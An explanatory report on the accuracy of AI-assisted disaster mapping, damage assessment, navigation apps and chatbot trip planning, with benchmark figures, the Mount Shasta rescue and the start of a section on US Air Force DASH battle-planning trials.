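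After the Ovit grounding, MAIB recommended that Britain's coastguard agency propose to the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, that ECDIS undergo annual performance checks. Such checks could find an alarm that made no sound, but they would not stop a crew from muting one that worked. Dover Coastguard also restricted who could cancel an alarm for a ship approaching the Varne Bank. MAIB believed that a clear radio warning at 04:11, 23 minutes before the grounding, would probably have alerted the crew in time.

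More detailed depth data could reduce the number of false alerts. Hydrographic offices usually hold many more measurements than they print on a chart, and a new international data format, S-102, is meant to make them available to ships. With this data, an ECDIS could draw a contour at exactly 11 metres for the ship in the earlier example, and the 14-metre-deep channel would no longer trigger a contour alert. DMAIB caution that this would require changes to the international standards and a way to handle very large files. Some parts of the world also lack detailed enough seabed surveys, and the investigators expect this to continue for many years.

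## Mapping roads and buildings from satellite images after disasters

Many of the places where relief workers operate have no detailed map. After an earthquake or a flood, volunteers draw one from satellite images. They increasingly start from draft outlines produced by a model, a program trained to recognise roads and buildings. Planners use the map to estimate how many people live in an area, work out how to reach them and estimate how many of their homes the disaster has damaged.

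### How volunteers make a relief map

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) organises much of this work. Its volunteers add to OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that anyone can edit. HOT's Tasking Manager website divides an area into grid squares. According to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, each volunteer maps the streets and buildings in a square, and an experienced mapper then checks the result.

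HOT also has an AI-assisted tool called fAIr, which runs on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to an article AWS wrote with a HOT manager, a volunteer opens an image on which the model has already drawn the buildings, corrects the outlines and approves them. Users can also retrain the model for the area they are mapping.

A third tool, the MapSwipe app, shows the same piece of an image to several volunteers and collects their judgements. Omran Najjar, who manages HOT's AI products, has described a plan to connect MapSwipe to fAIr. HOT would add volunteer-confirmed shapes to OpenStreetMap and might send difficult areas back to the Tasking Manager for manual mapping.

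HOT used all three tools after two earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026. It sent responders fAIr's first estimates within 24 hours. Meanwhile, 451 volunteers mapped about 53,000 buildings through the Tasking Manager in less than a week.

Meta created Rapid, another AI-assisted editor, which suggests roads as well as buildings. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Rapid* explains that suggestions appear in magenta. The mapper selects one, clicks "Use This Feature" and can edit it before uploading. Suggestions that nobody accepts are not added to OpenStreetMap. The wiki warns that the outlines probably won't divide terraced houses properly, and tells users to check every building. Development of Rapid stopped in April 2026, but the editor was still online in November.

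### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of proposed features that are real. Recall is the share of real features that the model finds.

Suppose an area has 10,000 buildings, and a model has 85% recall and 90% precision. It finds 8,500 buildings and misses 1,500. Those 8,500 make up 90% of its proposals, so it proposes about 9,444 shapes in total. The other 944 are false, and may be rocks or patches of vegetation.

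| | Model's map | After a reviewer deletes the false shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Real buildings on the map | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| False buildings on the map | 944 | 0 |
| Real buildings missing | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Total on the map | 9,444 | 8,500 |
| Precision | 90% | 100% |
| Recall | 85% | 85% |

Deleting the false shapes improves the map but makes the building count less accurate, because the false buildings had offset some of the missing ones. At five people per building, the real population is 50,000, but planners would estimate about 47,000 from the model's map and 42,500 from the reviewed one.

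A reviewer can still find buildings missing from the automated map by searching the whole image, but nothing on the screen shows where to look. Students in Skitka's study often missed events when their automated aid didn't prompt them.

Tests of a detection model can fail to count the buildings it missed. *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2021) describes a set of about 900,000 images, each centred on a reported building detection. People judged whether a building was really there. Their answers could be used to estimate precision but not recall, because nobody had looked for buildings elsewhere.

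### Mapping with and without AI help

Masaryk University's *User testing of AI-assisted mapping tool fAIr* (2025) gives the results of an online experiment that compared fAIr with JOSM, an editor in which people draw buildings themselves. In November 2024, 26 volunteers each spent 45 minutes mapping one place with fAIr and 45 minutes mapping another with JOSM. Half started with fAIr and half with JOSM.

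| | Buildings per minute, JOSM | Buildings per minute, fAIr | Mapped correctly, JOSM | Mapped correctly, fAIr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 4.23 | 1.97 | 86.1% | 78.2% |
| 14 beginners | 2.89 | 2.08 | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| 12 experienced mappers | 5.69 | 1.84 | 93.5% | 75.4% |

AI assistance slowed the beginners but had little effect on their accuracy. With it, the experienced mappers worked at about a third of their usual speed, and the share of buildings they got wrong rose from about 7% to 25%.

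This does not necessarily mean that participants trusted the model too much. They complained that it often merged separate buildings into one outline, and that fAIr did not let them map complicated buildings properly. JOSM has special tools for drawing buildings, and an expert can probably draw a new outline faster than repair a bad one.

An earlier HOT experiment had a more favourable result. In a post on OpenStreetMap's website, bo_hot (2021) reported that beginners mapped much faster with Rapid than with iD, OpenStreetMap's simpler web editor, with no significant effect on quality. Advanced mappers slowed down at first but later became more efficient. The choice of manual editor may explain part of the difference between the experiments. HOT left JOSM out of the earlier one because most beginners had never used it.

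NetHope's *fAIr, Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT)* reports that fAIr doubled mapping efficiency, but participants in the Czech experiment mapped less than half as many buildings per minute with it as without it. They used the first version, and HOT has since been working on a different model, so their results may not apply to the current version. The experiment also measured the share of mapped buildings that were correct, which is closer to precision than to recall, so it does not show whether fAIr's users overlooked more buildings.

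Even when AI assistance speeds up mapping, someone still has to check the extra buildings. If a beginner who gets 80% of buildings right goes from mapping three a minute to six, their mistakes per minute double too. HOT warned in 2021 that this could worsen a shortage of experienced checkers. HeiGIT's *AI-assisted mapping* notes that much of the improvement in quality happens during human validation.

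### Small buildings and sparse villages

*A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026) tested seven global datasets in 135 places, many of them in poorer countries. Three of the datasets contain outlines of individual buildings. The figures below are medians across the places.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Buildings mapped per real building |
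|---|---|---|---|
| Overture Maps | 72% | 93% | 1.16 |
| Global Building Atlas | 53% | 72% | 1.17 |
| 3D-GloBFP | 46% | 45% | 0.90 |

3D-GloBFP found fewer than half of the buildings, but its total was the closest to the true count because it added nearly as many false buildings as it missed real ones. A planner who needs only a rough count for a whole city might still find it useful, but someone sending teams to particular houses would not.

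A model can have low precision even when the buildings it outlines are real. In most places, an outline counted as correct only if its overlap with the real building was at least half of the area the two covered together. If a model merges three equal houses into one outline, each house makes up only a third of it, so the result is counted as one false building and three missing ones.

Overture's lead may be overstated, because it includes data from OpenStreetMap, which was also the source of some of the reference maps. Its matched outlines overlapped the reference outlines by a median of 96.5%, compared with 62.5% and 58.2% for the other two datasets. Such close agreement suggests that some of the outlines in Overture and the reference maps were the same drawings.

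Small buildings were the hardest to map accurately. False shapes had median areas of about 58 to 72 square metres, compared with 87 to 116 for correctly matched ones. The Global Building Atlas and especially 3D-GloBFP did worse where most buildings were smaller than 80 square metres. The other four datasets, which mark squares of land as built-up instead of outlining buildings, were generally least accurate where there were fewer than 20 buildings per square kilometre and most accurate above 300. Scattered rural homes are therefore more likely to be mapped wrongly than buildings in a dense city district.

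Accuracy also varies between continents. *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025) compared its building counts with reference data and found 0.69 mapped buildings for each one in the reference data in South America and 1.19 in Europe. It had no ratio for Africa, so it estimated the continent's total using ratios from elsewhere.

### How one wrong road changes a plan

Precision and recall count every feature equally. A map with 99 of 100 road segments has 99% recall, whether the missing segment is a dead end or the only road to a town.

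Suppose a hospital serves four villages. Village A (4,000 people) is 20 minutes away, and village C (3,000 people) is 30 minutes away. Village B (6,000 people) is 25 minutes beyond A, over a bridge, or 45 minutes beyond C, by a rough track. Village D (2,000 people) is 10 minutes beyond B. Everyone can reach the hospital within an hour until a flood destroys the bridge.

| Map used after the flood | Hospital to B | Hospital to D | People within an hour |
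|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 75 min | 85 min | 7,000 |
| Old image that still shows the bridge | 45 min | 55 min | 15,000 |
| Bridge removed, but the track from C to B is missing | No route | No route | 7,000 |
| Bridge removed, but a false 15-minute road joins C and D | 55 min | 45 min | 15,000 |

The old image and the false road both make 8,000 people appear to be within an hour of the hospital when they are not. The missing track does not change that count, but it might lead a planner to reserve a helicopter for villages that a truck could reach.

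An outdated map can delay a driver by more than the extra time the detour takes. If the broken bridge is 10 minutes beyond A, a driver with the old map takes 30 minutes to reach it, 30 to return, and then 75 to reach B through C. The journey takes 135 minutes instead of the planned 45.

Researchers who estimate access to hospitals use two main methods, and missing roads affect them differently. One finds routes along mapped roads, so a village with no mapped road nearby counts as unreachable. The other divides the land into small squares and assumes people can cross each one at a speed that depends on the terrain. According to *Global maps of travel time to emergency and tertiary hospitals* (2026), the two methods' estimates of access differed by 300,000 people in a flooded part of Mozambique because the road map was incomplete.

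The land-based method can also be wrong, because it can assume a way across land that nobody can cross. Even a complete road map would not make the travel times reliable, because both methods commonly leave out traffic. In Lagos, Nigeria, the land-based method gave a median journey of 5 minutes and the road-based method gave 11, but the actual drive took 50.

Adding missing roads can take a lot of work. For *Modeling spatial access to cervical cancer screening services in Ondo State, Nigeria*, researchers had to digitise 5,615 road segments from satellite images before they could estimate travel times between population centres and clinics, because OpenStreetMap showed little more than highways. In Mozambique, volunteers mapped many features only after Cyclone Idai in 2019. *Assessing road criticality and loss of healthcare accessibility during floods* concluded that most of these features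 had probably existed before the storm, so anyone planning in the storm's first days would have had a much less complete map.

### A damage map checked on the ground

Models can also estimate which buildings a disaster has damaged. On 24 March 2023, a tornado hit the town of Rolling Fork, Mississippi, and a satellite took a clear image the next day. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team from Microsoft and the American Red Cross used the image. The team marked 153 examples of damaged buildings, intact buildings and background, and trained a model on that one image. On 26 March, the Red Cross received a damage score for each of 1,347 buildings.

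Red Cross workers later surveyed 909 addresses in the town, and the researchers matched 830 of them to buildings on the map. The researchers also checked the model against their own judgments of 250 random buildings in the satellite image.

| Damage map compared with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' reading of the image | 96% | 74% |
| Ground survey: major damage or destroyed | 86% | 80% |
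| Ground survey: destroyed only | 84% | 90% |

The map missed one in five buildings with major damage or worse, and one in ten of those destroyed. About one in seven of the buildings it flagged did not have major damage, although some may have had minor damage. The check against the image had suggested only about one false alarm in 25. People reading the same image as the model can make the same mistakes, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than a visit to the building.

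The recall figures may be slightly too high because they exclude 79 surveyed addresses that had no mapped building within 20 metres. Some of these addresses were probably located incorrectly, but others could have been damaged buildings missing from the map.

The Red Cross wanted the map to inform its work over the following week and eventually sent more than 800 disaster workers. The study measured the map's accuracy but not its benefit to the response, and the paper does not report whether the map changed where any of the workers went.

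### Damage that the models missed

Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, had less encouraging results when they examined two damage maps, one by Microsoft and one by Google, made after the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. Of 38 hospitals and dialysis centres, seven had serious damage, and each map identified three of those seven. With so few damaged buildings, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%.

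The researchers had ground reports only for the dialysis centres and judged damage to the hospitals from satellite images. Microsoft's map found all three damaged hospitals but none of the four damaged dialysis centres. Google's map found two of the hospitals and one of the centres.

Some of the buildings that the maps missed had collapsed completely. Microsoft's method measures damage within a building's old outline, so it doesn't count rubble that has fallen outside. Ramachandran and colleagues also tried marking a facility as damaged if it stood in one of the worst-hit neighbourhoods. This raised the number of damaged facilities found from three of seven to five on Microsoft's map and four on Google's, but it also produced more false alarms. The maps were better at showing which districts needed help than at showing that a particular clinic was safe.

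Damage can also be invisible in the image. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) tested a model on free satellite images in which each pixel covers 10 metres. The model did well on floods and wildfires but detected none of the damage from an earthquake in Mexico, which had affected small buildings scattered across a city. Human experts could not see the damage at that resolution either.

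*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that clouds hid 65,000 of the 110,000 mapped buildings around Black River, Jamaica, after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. The researchers estimated that their damage map had a recall of 96% there, but only for the buildings they could assess. They marked the hidden buildings as unknown, which a planner should not read as undamaged.

Much of the damage from the June 2026 earthquake in Caracas was inside buildings or in weak lower storeys, where satellite images taken from directly overhead could not show it. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *2026 Venezuela earthquake* describes its Caracas damage map as an aid for deciding what people should examine. It describes the results for individual buildings as advisory and the neighbourhood totals as more reliable.

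The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) asked MapSwipe volunteers to check the Venezuelan damage maps. According to HOT's *Validated damage areas*, the volunteers saw only areas that fAIr or Microsoft's model had flagged, and answered "damaged" or "not sure". If more than half chose "damaged", HOT recorded the damage as confirmed. This check could expose false alarms but not damaged areas that both models had missed. The International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Earthquake in Venezuela* lists a map of "AI generated, Human validated building damages" among the resources for responders. Readers of that title might assume that volunteers had also checked the unflagged areas.

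An early estimate of rubble in Venezuela entered national planning after a correction. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) used AI, satellite images and engineering assumptions to estimate 1.2 million tonnes, and warned that inspectors needed to check the figure on the ground. UNDP's *The power of data* reports that better images and field checks raised the estimate to 2.1 million tonnes by mid-July. A clearance plan based on the first figure would have allowed for little more than half the rubble.

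Responders may not ask how accurate automated damage assessments are. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, trained 91 disaster workers to use a model that assesses damage from drone images. The workers asked only one question about how the model was evaluated, and most wanted to know whether its output would fit their existing work. The researchers had used the model after Hurricanes Debby and Helene to assess 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. They inspected all of its results before passing them on. They also had to correct building outlines that did not line up with the images, a problem that reduced the model's performance by at least 39%.

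### Estimating what is missing

To estimate recall, someone has to check land where the model may have missed buildings. Suppose the area with 10,000 buildings covers 400 grid squares. A coordinator picks 40 at random and asks a careful mapper to draw every building in them without seeing the existing map. If the mapper finds 1,000 buildings and the map has 850 of them, the map's estimated recall is 85%. The reviewed map has 8,500 buildings in total, so the area probably has about 8,500 / 0.85 = 10,000 buildings, of which about 1,500 are missing from the map.

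This estimate of recall would have a margin of error of about two percentage points if the missing buildings were scattered at random. The real margin is likely to be wider, because a model may miss a whole hamlet at once. The coordinator can estimate this wider margin from how much the results differ between squares.

*Quantifying geographic accessibility to improve efficiency of entomological monitoring*, a study of travel to insect-monitoring sites, checked road data for Uganda's Koboko district in 25 random squares of one square kilometre each. Seven squares had visible roads but none on OpenStreetMap. How complete the map appeared depended on the resolution of the images used to check it. Across the whole sample, OpenStreetMap had only 28% of the road length visible in images with half-metre pixels, but its total road length was within 3% of that visible in images with three-metre pixels.

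In *The world's user-generated road map is more than 80% complete*, Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball (2017) estimated the completeness of OpenStreetMap in every country by comparing it with satellite images by eye and using a statistical model. The global average would have been a poor guide to Koboko. A relief team needs a figure for the district it is about to enter, and checking a few dozen map squares may be enough to show whether the map is badly incomplete.

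Microsoft's HASTE software lets analysts check a sample of existing building outlines and estimate how many buildings are damaged, with a margin of error. Because this sample excludes buildings without outlines, analysts must sample areas of land instead to include them.

Checking random squares is inefficient where most of the land is empty. More than 90% of the images that Google's researchers sampled across Africa contained no buildings. *DISCount* (2023) describes a method in which people are more likely to check squares where a model has detected something. A square with five times the usual chance of selection then counts for a fifth as much in the estimate. In a test on damaged buildings in Palu, Indonesia, this gave more accurate totals than choosing squares at random. Squares where the model detected nothing still need some chance of selection, because a village it missed entirely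 would be in one of them.

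## Route and time estimates from navigation apps and chatbots

A relief planner may check a sample of the map before relying on it, but a driver who gets directions from a phone usually sees only the finished route. That route may come from software that searches a stored road network, a chatbot that writes directions as text, or a chatbot that passes the question to a mapping service, and each can produce different kinds of errors.

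### How an app and a chatbot produce a route

A navigation app stores roads as a network of junctions joined by segments. Each segment has a travel time and other attributes, such as its surface, any one-way restriction and the height of any bridge over it. A standard method, Dijkstra's algorithm, finds the quickest route according to the stored data by working outwards from the start, always continuing from the unexplored junction it can reach soonest, until it gets to the destination.

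Suppose an app is choosing between two routes for a truck 3.8 metres tall, a 20-minute road under a bridge with 3.5 metres of clearance and a 28-minute bypass. If the app has both the truck's height and the bridge's clearance, it chooses the bypass. If either figure is missing, it sends the truck under the bridge because that route is faster, even though the search worked correctly.

A language model on its own has no road network to search, so it writes directions using patterns learned from text. Its directions to a famous viewpoint may be right because many people have described the way there. For an obscure path, it can write a plausible trail name or bus time that doesn't exist.

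When a chatbot has a mapping tool, the model turns the request into a query, the tool computes the route, and the model describes the result. This should prevent most invented roads, but the model can still send a query for the wrong place or misreport the result.

| Problem | Navigation app | Chatbot alone | Chatbot with a mapping tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed road | Uses the road until someone updates the data | May have no information about the closure | Depends on the tool's data and on when the model last checked |
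| Unsuitable vehicle | Needs the vehicle's size and the road's limits | May give directions for an ordinary car | May leave the vehicle out of the query |
| Invented trail | Only if the map contains a false one | Can write one | Can add one when describing the route |
| Old timetable | Uses it until someone updates the data | May repeat one from an old web page | Can look up a current one, if the tool has it |
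| Parking or ascent | Often times only the drive, or assumes an average walker | May leave them out | May copy the drive time into the plan as the whole journey |

### Accidents involving navigation devices

In *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) used news reports to study accidents involving navigation devices because no official database of such accidents existed. They searched a news database for English-language stories published since 2010 and found 408 relevant articles. After they removed opinion columns and repeated reports of the same event, 158 incidents remained. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science then classified the incidents.

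| Type of incident | Number | Share of 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 90 | 57% |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| Long detour | 25 | 16% |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | 4% |
| Trespassing | 5 | 3% |

In total, 52 people died. The most common crashes involved a single vehicle (51 incidents), which often hit a low bridge or a wall on a narrow road.

The reports gave enough detail to identify a technological cause in 120 incidents. In 64 of these (53%), the map included the road but had missing or incorrect information about it, most often its width or surface (30 incidents) or the clearance under a bridge (17). Only five incidents involved a missing or incorrect map feature, although a missing road can cut a village off from a relief plan.

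Another 15 incidents began with the wrong destination. A group of skiers heading for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, arrived in Plagne, a town in southern France 715 km away. The mistake resembles the one on the flight to Cali, where one label also referred to two places.

Unclear instructions contributed to 18 incidents, and unsuitable route preferences to another 18. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" through rural Nevada, which included a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. The device offered a choice of routes without the information needed to choose safely.

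Better routes would not have prevented all the deaths. Distraction played a part in 21 fatal incidents, including one in which a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

These figures cannot show how often navigation devices cause accidents, because news reports don't give the total number of incidents or trips. Journalists are more likely to cover deaths and unusual events, and 97% of the articles came from five English-speaking countries. If a driver dies alone, nobody may discover that the device played a part. Where Lin and colleagues could tell whether the driver was local, 78% of the incidents involved drivers from outside the area, but this may be partly because people use navigation more when they are away from home.

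The reports also do not include the accidents that navigation devices prevented. The researchers thought the devices had probably saved many lives, for example by guiding people to emergency services and keeping them from getting lost.

### A one-hour drive that takes almost two hours

A correct travel time can still produce a bad plan if it covers only part of the journey. Suppose a chatbot's itinerary has a family leave their hotel at 9:00 for a 10:00 guided tour in a national park. The mapping tool correctly estimated the drive at one hour, but visitors have to park at the entrance and take a shuttle bus.

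| Part of the journey | Minutes in the itinerary | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 60 | 60 |
| Parking and paying | 0 | 10 |
| Waiting for a shuttle that runs every 20 minutes | 0 | 10 on average |
| Riding the shuttle | 0 | 15 |
| Walking to the meeting point | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 105 |

The family would arrive at about 10:45. To be sure of arriving on time, they should allow for the longest wait, 20 minutes, and leave at 8:05.

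The same omission affects the rest of the day. Walking and taking the shuttle back to the car takes another 35 minutes on average. If the tour ends at noon and the itinerary allows an hour to reach a restaurant for 13:00, the visitors would get there at about 13:35 and still have to park.

People make similar mistakes without software. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take, even when similar plans have taken longer before. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who introduced the term in 1979, argued that people imagine the task going smoothly and neglect how long such tasks usually take. Hayes-Roth's students planned more errands than they could finish, even by their own estimates.

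Measured travel data can correct people's underestimates because it includes the queues and wrong turns they forget to consider. If an app has timed thousands of cars on the same road at the same hour, its estimate should usually be more accurate than a visitor's guess. But the measurements have to come from comparable journeys. Estimates that leave out traffic can be far too short, as they were for hospital journeys in Lagos, and records from fit, experienced hikers would be a poor guide for a beginner.

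### The climbers on Mount Shasta

In August 2026, three novice hikers used Google's chatbot Gemini to help plan a climb of Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot volcano in California. The ascent took them 16 hours instead of the eight they had planned, and they needed rescuing the next day.

ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) quotes the Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office, which said Gemini had advised three hikers to bring "far less food and water than their group required". The hikers had relied heavily on the chatbot for information about the route and what to pack. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), they told rangers that it had also recommended simple carbohydrates over fats because fats take too long to digest.

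Besides Gemini, the climbers used YouTube and a smartphone app, according to FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*. That article, which draws on a US Forest Service press release, is the source of most of the times below.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 03:00 | The hikers leave camp at 8,400 feet with food and water for an eight-hour climb |
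| 12:00 | The recommended time to turn back passes |
| 13:00 | They reach about 11,000 feet, discuss turning back and continue |
| 15:00 | They rest at about 12,800 feet, where one group advises them to turn back and another encourages them to go on |
| 19:00 | They reach the summit |
| About 20:00 | They call for help finding the way down |
| About midnight | They stop for the night at about 11,000 feet, one of them with an injured knee |
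| Monday, 09:30 | Rangers reach them |
| 18:30 | The rescue ends at the trailhead |

The U.S. Forest Service describes the Clear Creek route as the easiest way up the mountain. It requires no technical climbing, but no established trail leads to the summit. Two people died on the route in 2025 (U.S. Forest Service, 2025). After the phone they were using for navigation stopped working, the hikers had to find their way down in the dark and wandered into a steep canyon. They lacked the warm clothing and emergency shelter needed for a night in the open. Strong winds later prevented a helicopter from lifting them out.

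An eight-hour climb would have brought the climbers to the summit at 11:00, an hour before the recommended turnaround time. By 13:00, they had been climbing for ten hours and had gained only 2,600 of the 5,779 feet between their camp and the summit. They could have seen from a watch and an altitude reading that the plan had failed. They themselves decided to continue, and did so again two hours later, although they reported not feeling great.

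It is unclear from the news reports whether Gemini produced the eight-hour estimate or the hikers gave it that figure. If the hikers supplied it, the amounts of food and water may have been enough for the trip they described, but not for an unexpected night on the mountain. The hikers said they had "relied too much on AI rather than our own critical thinking". Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, told Jefferson Public Radio that the information "wasn't terrible" and that the hikers had made bad decisions on the climb. He also thought AI could make inexperienced hikers overconfident.

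This was the first year Meyers had seen incidents involving AI on the mountain. The two others did not require a rescue. One visitor carried a very poor AI-generated map, and another camped in a prohibited area that ChatGPT had recommended. Three incidents are weak evidence of the overall risk, and there is no count of how many visitors used AI successfully.

Season matters as much as distance in the mountains. Landymore's *AI Chatbots Are Putting Clueless Hikers in Danger* describes two hikers near Vancouver who set out in flat-soled sneakers, reached spring snow, and had to call rescuers, who brought them boots.

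### How well models read maps

Someone without a suitable mapping tool might give a chatbot a picture of a map. *MapReason-OSM* (Venkatanarayanan and Isaac, 2026) tested this in June 2026 with street maps of ten American city centres. Seven models received only the image and the question, and a program compared their answers with the street network behind each map.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
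|---|---|---|
| Give a legal route through a required point | 98% | 98% |
| Find a step-free route | 74% | 70% |
| Route around a closure marked on the map | 56% | 57% |
| Pick the location with the shortest total road distance to several points | 20% | 17% |

The route scores measure whether a route was legal, not whether it was the shortest. The cases in the bottom row are deliberately hard, because the researchers excluded any map on which the closest location in a straight line was the right answer. In everyday use, choosing that location would sometimes work. The closure scores are more worrying for a traveller, since both models failed to give a legal route more than 40% of the time, even with the closure drawn in red.

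Zooming in could also change the answer. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, averaged only 73% agreement between its answers at two zoom levels, although both images contained the information it needed.

Newer models have trouble with contour maps, which hikers use to judge how steep a route is. Each contour line joins points of equal height. If a point lies inside a ring labelled 900 metres, and the next ring outwards is labelled 890, the point is on a hill. But if the 890 label is printed nearer the point, a model may match it to the inner ring and incorrectly place the point in a hollow.

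In *TerraArt*, Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu (2026) tested this in November 2026 by moving each label along its own line. The models had to say whether a point was higher or lower than most of its surroundings, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model | Correct when the nearest label belonged to the inner ring | Correct when it belonged to the next ring out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% |
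| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% |

GPT-6 Luna did much worse than guessing on the harder maps because it usually followed the nearest label. Two of the researchers, who weren't told which maps were which, got 107 of 108 answers right.

The problem is likely to arise on real maps. Kawakatsu and colleagues drew maps of Japanese terrain using the default label placement in a common plotting program. At 78% of the points inside a labelled ring, the nearest label belonged to a different line. The open models did better on real terrain when they were also given a sentence stating the heights of the surrounding lines, so giving a model elevation data as text is safer than giving it a picture.

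### How well models plan trips

An itinerary fails if any essential part of it fails. If a plan has eight independent conditions and a model meets each one 95% of the time, about 66% of its plans will meet all eight.

Timing is especially difficult because each booking affects the next. *WorldTravel* (2026) gives the example of a 10:30 museum entry that pushes lunch past noon and leaves less time in the afternoon. In its February 2026 test, GPT-5.2 broke 21.92% of the firm requirements on average. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the only three models that produced workable plans more than 15% of the time.

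*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI agents, which are models that can use tools, in July 2026. The agents planned trips by searching invented but consistent records of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. The best agent, using GPT-5.6, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable trips, and the median agent did so for 6.6%.

GPT-5.6 was weakest at inferring needs that travellers had not stated, such as particular facilities for someone with a disability. It met these needs in 46.3% of the tasks that involved them, and passed each of the other kinds of check at least 86.7% of the time. Someone who stated every need might therefore get better plans than the headline score suggests. The best agent at avoiding impossible travel times within a day produced them in 13.3% of cases, and the worst in 93.8%.

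*Trip+* (June 2026) found that agents often lost track of users' earlier requests as a conversation went on. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best at keeping track of them and also produced the best valid plans. If a traveler mentions a wheelchair at the start and changes the hotel later, the new hotel may not be accessible, so it is worth checking.

A plan can also become wrong after the agent has finished checking it. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in November 2026 in a simulation based on six real cities, where traffic, weather and opening times could change during a task. On tasks where conditions stayed the same, such as identifying or finding a suitable place, the strongest agent succeeded on its first attempt 38% of the time. When conditions changed, scores fell by 70% or 79%, depending on the version of the test. A 70% fall would turn a score of 30% into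 9%.

The researchers chose changes that made the original answer wrong, so most ordinary trips would not suffer as badly. The agents could have found the changes with their tools, but they often failed to check again. A traveller can avoid some of these errors by asking for fresh information just before leaving.

Another approach is to leave the scheduling to a program designed for it. In *ROAM* (2026), a system finds places that match the user's preferences, and an optimisation program arranges them into a feasible itinerary. The survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) describes a related system that uses verification tools to find and repair broken plans, and that performs much better than models working from prompts alone. Such tools can catch a visit outside opening hours only if someone has supplied the right hours. They would also accept the one-hour park journey if their data left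 out the shuttle.

### Whether people improve an agent's plan

A person can review the plan instead. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well this works with 248 online participants. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model than those in the 2026 tests, wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws.

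The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group could only accept the agent's work, another could edit the plan beforehand, and a third could check and change each action as the agent carried it out. The last group could do both. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| Task and original plan | Accept only | Edit plan | Check actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
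| Exchange currency (flawed) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card (flawed) | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair (flawed) | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms (correct) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights (correct) | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plans did not reliably improve the results, and the average differences were not statistically significant. It helped with the currency task, where the agent had combined two transactions in one step and would carry out only one of them. Users could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. In the alarm task, editing a correct plan made the result significantly worse, a clear case of under-reliance. Editing also lowered the quality of the other two correct plans.

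The trip to Japan shows why approving a plan is not enough. The original plan was correct, but when carrying it out, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants who could check each action got the right result more than 20% of the time, compared with 6% or less for the others, but most participants who could check still let the wrong itinerary through.

Most participants trusted the flawed plans. One reported mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine". The study counted such trust as mistaken, which is a little harsh for the credit-card task, where the agent got the right result 78% of the time despite the flaw. Participants who were more involved found the work more demanding and felt less confident about it.

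With a better agent, more of the plan would be correct to begin with, so users' changes would be more likely to make it worse. He and colleagues suggested, but did not test, having the agent do a trial run first so that users could see both the plan and its result before deciding whether to change anything. In the Japan task, the user would have seen the chosen itinerary while they could still reject it.

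## US Air Force trials of machine-written battle plans

Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, may have only minutes to check a plan. In 2025, the US Air Force began a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which battle managers worked on simulated combat problems with and without AI software. In the best-known result, 97% of the best program's plans were workable, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote.

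### Three trials of three different tasks

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first trial. American and Canadian battle managers completed a combat scenario with their usual tools, then similar scenarios with software that four companies and a military team had written during the two-week event. Six companies and a military team took part in each of the next two trials, and British personnel joined the third. The Air Force has not named the companies.

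Each trial tested a different decision. DASH 3 came closest to a complete plan, or "course of action". For example, a plan for a bomber to attack a target also had to cover the bomber's route, refuelling, intelligence support and protection from air defences.

| Trial | Decision | Time | Options | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What can be done about a target or other object | Seven times faster with software | Software gave three times as many valid ones | Software and people made errors at similar rates |
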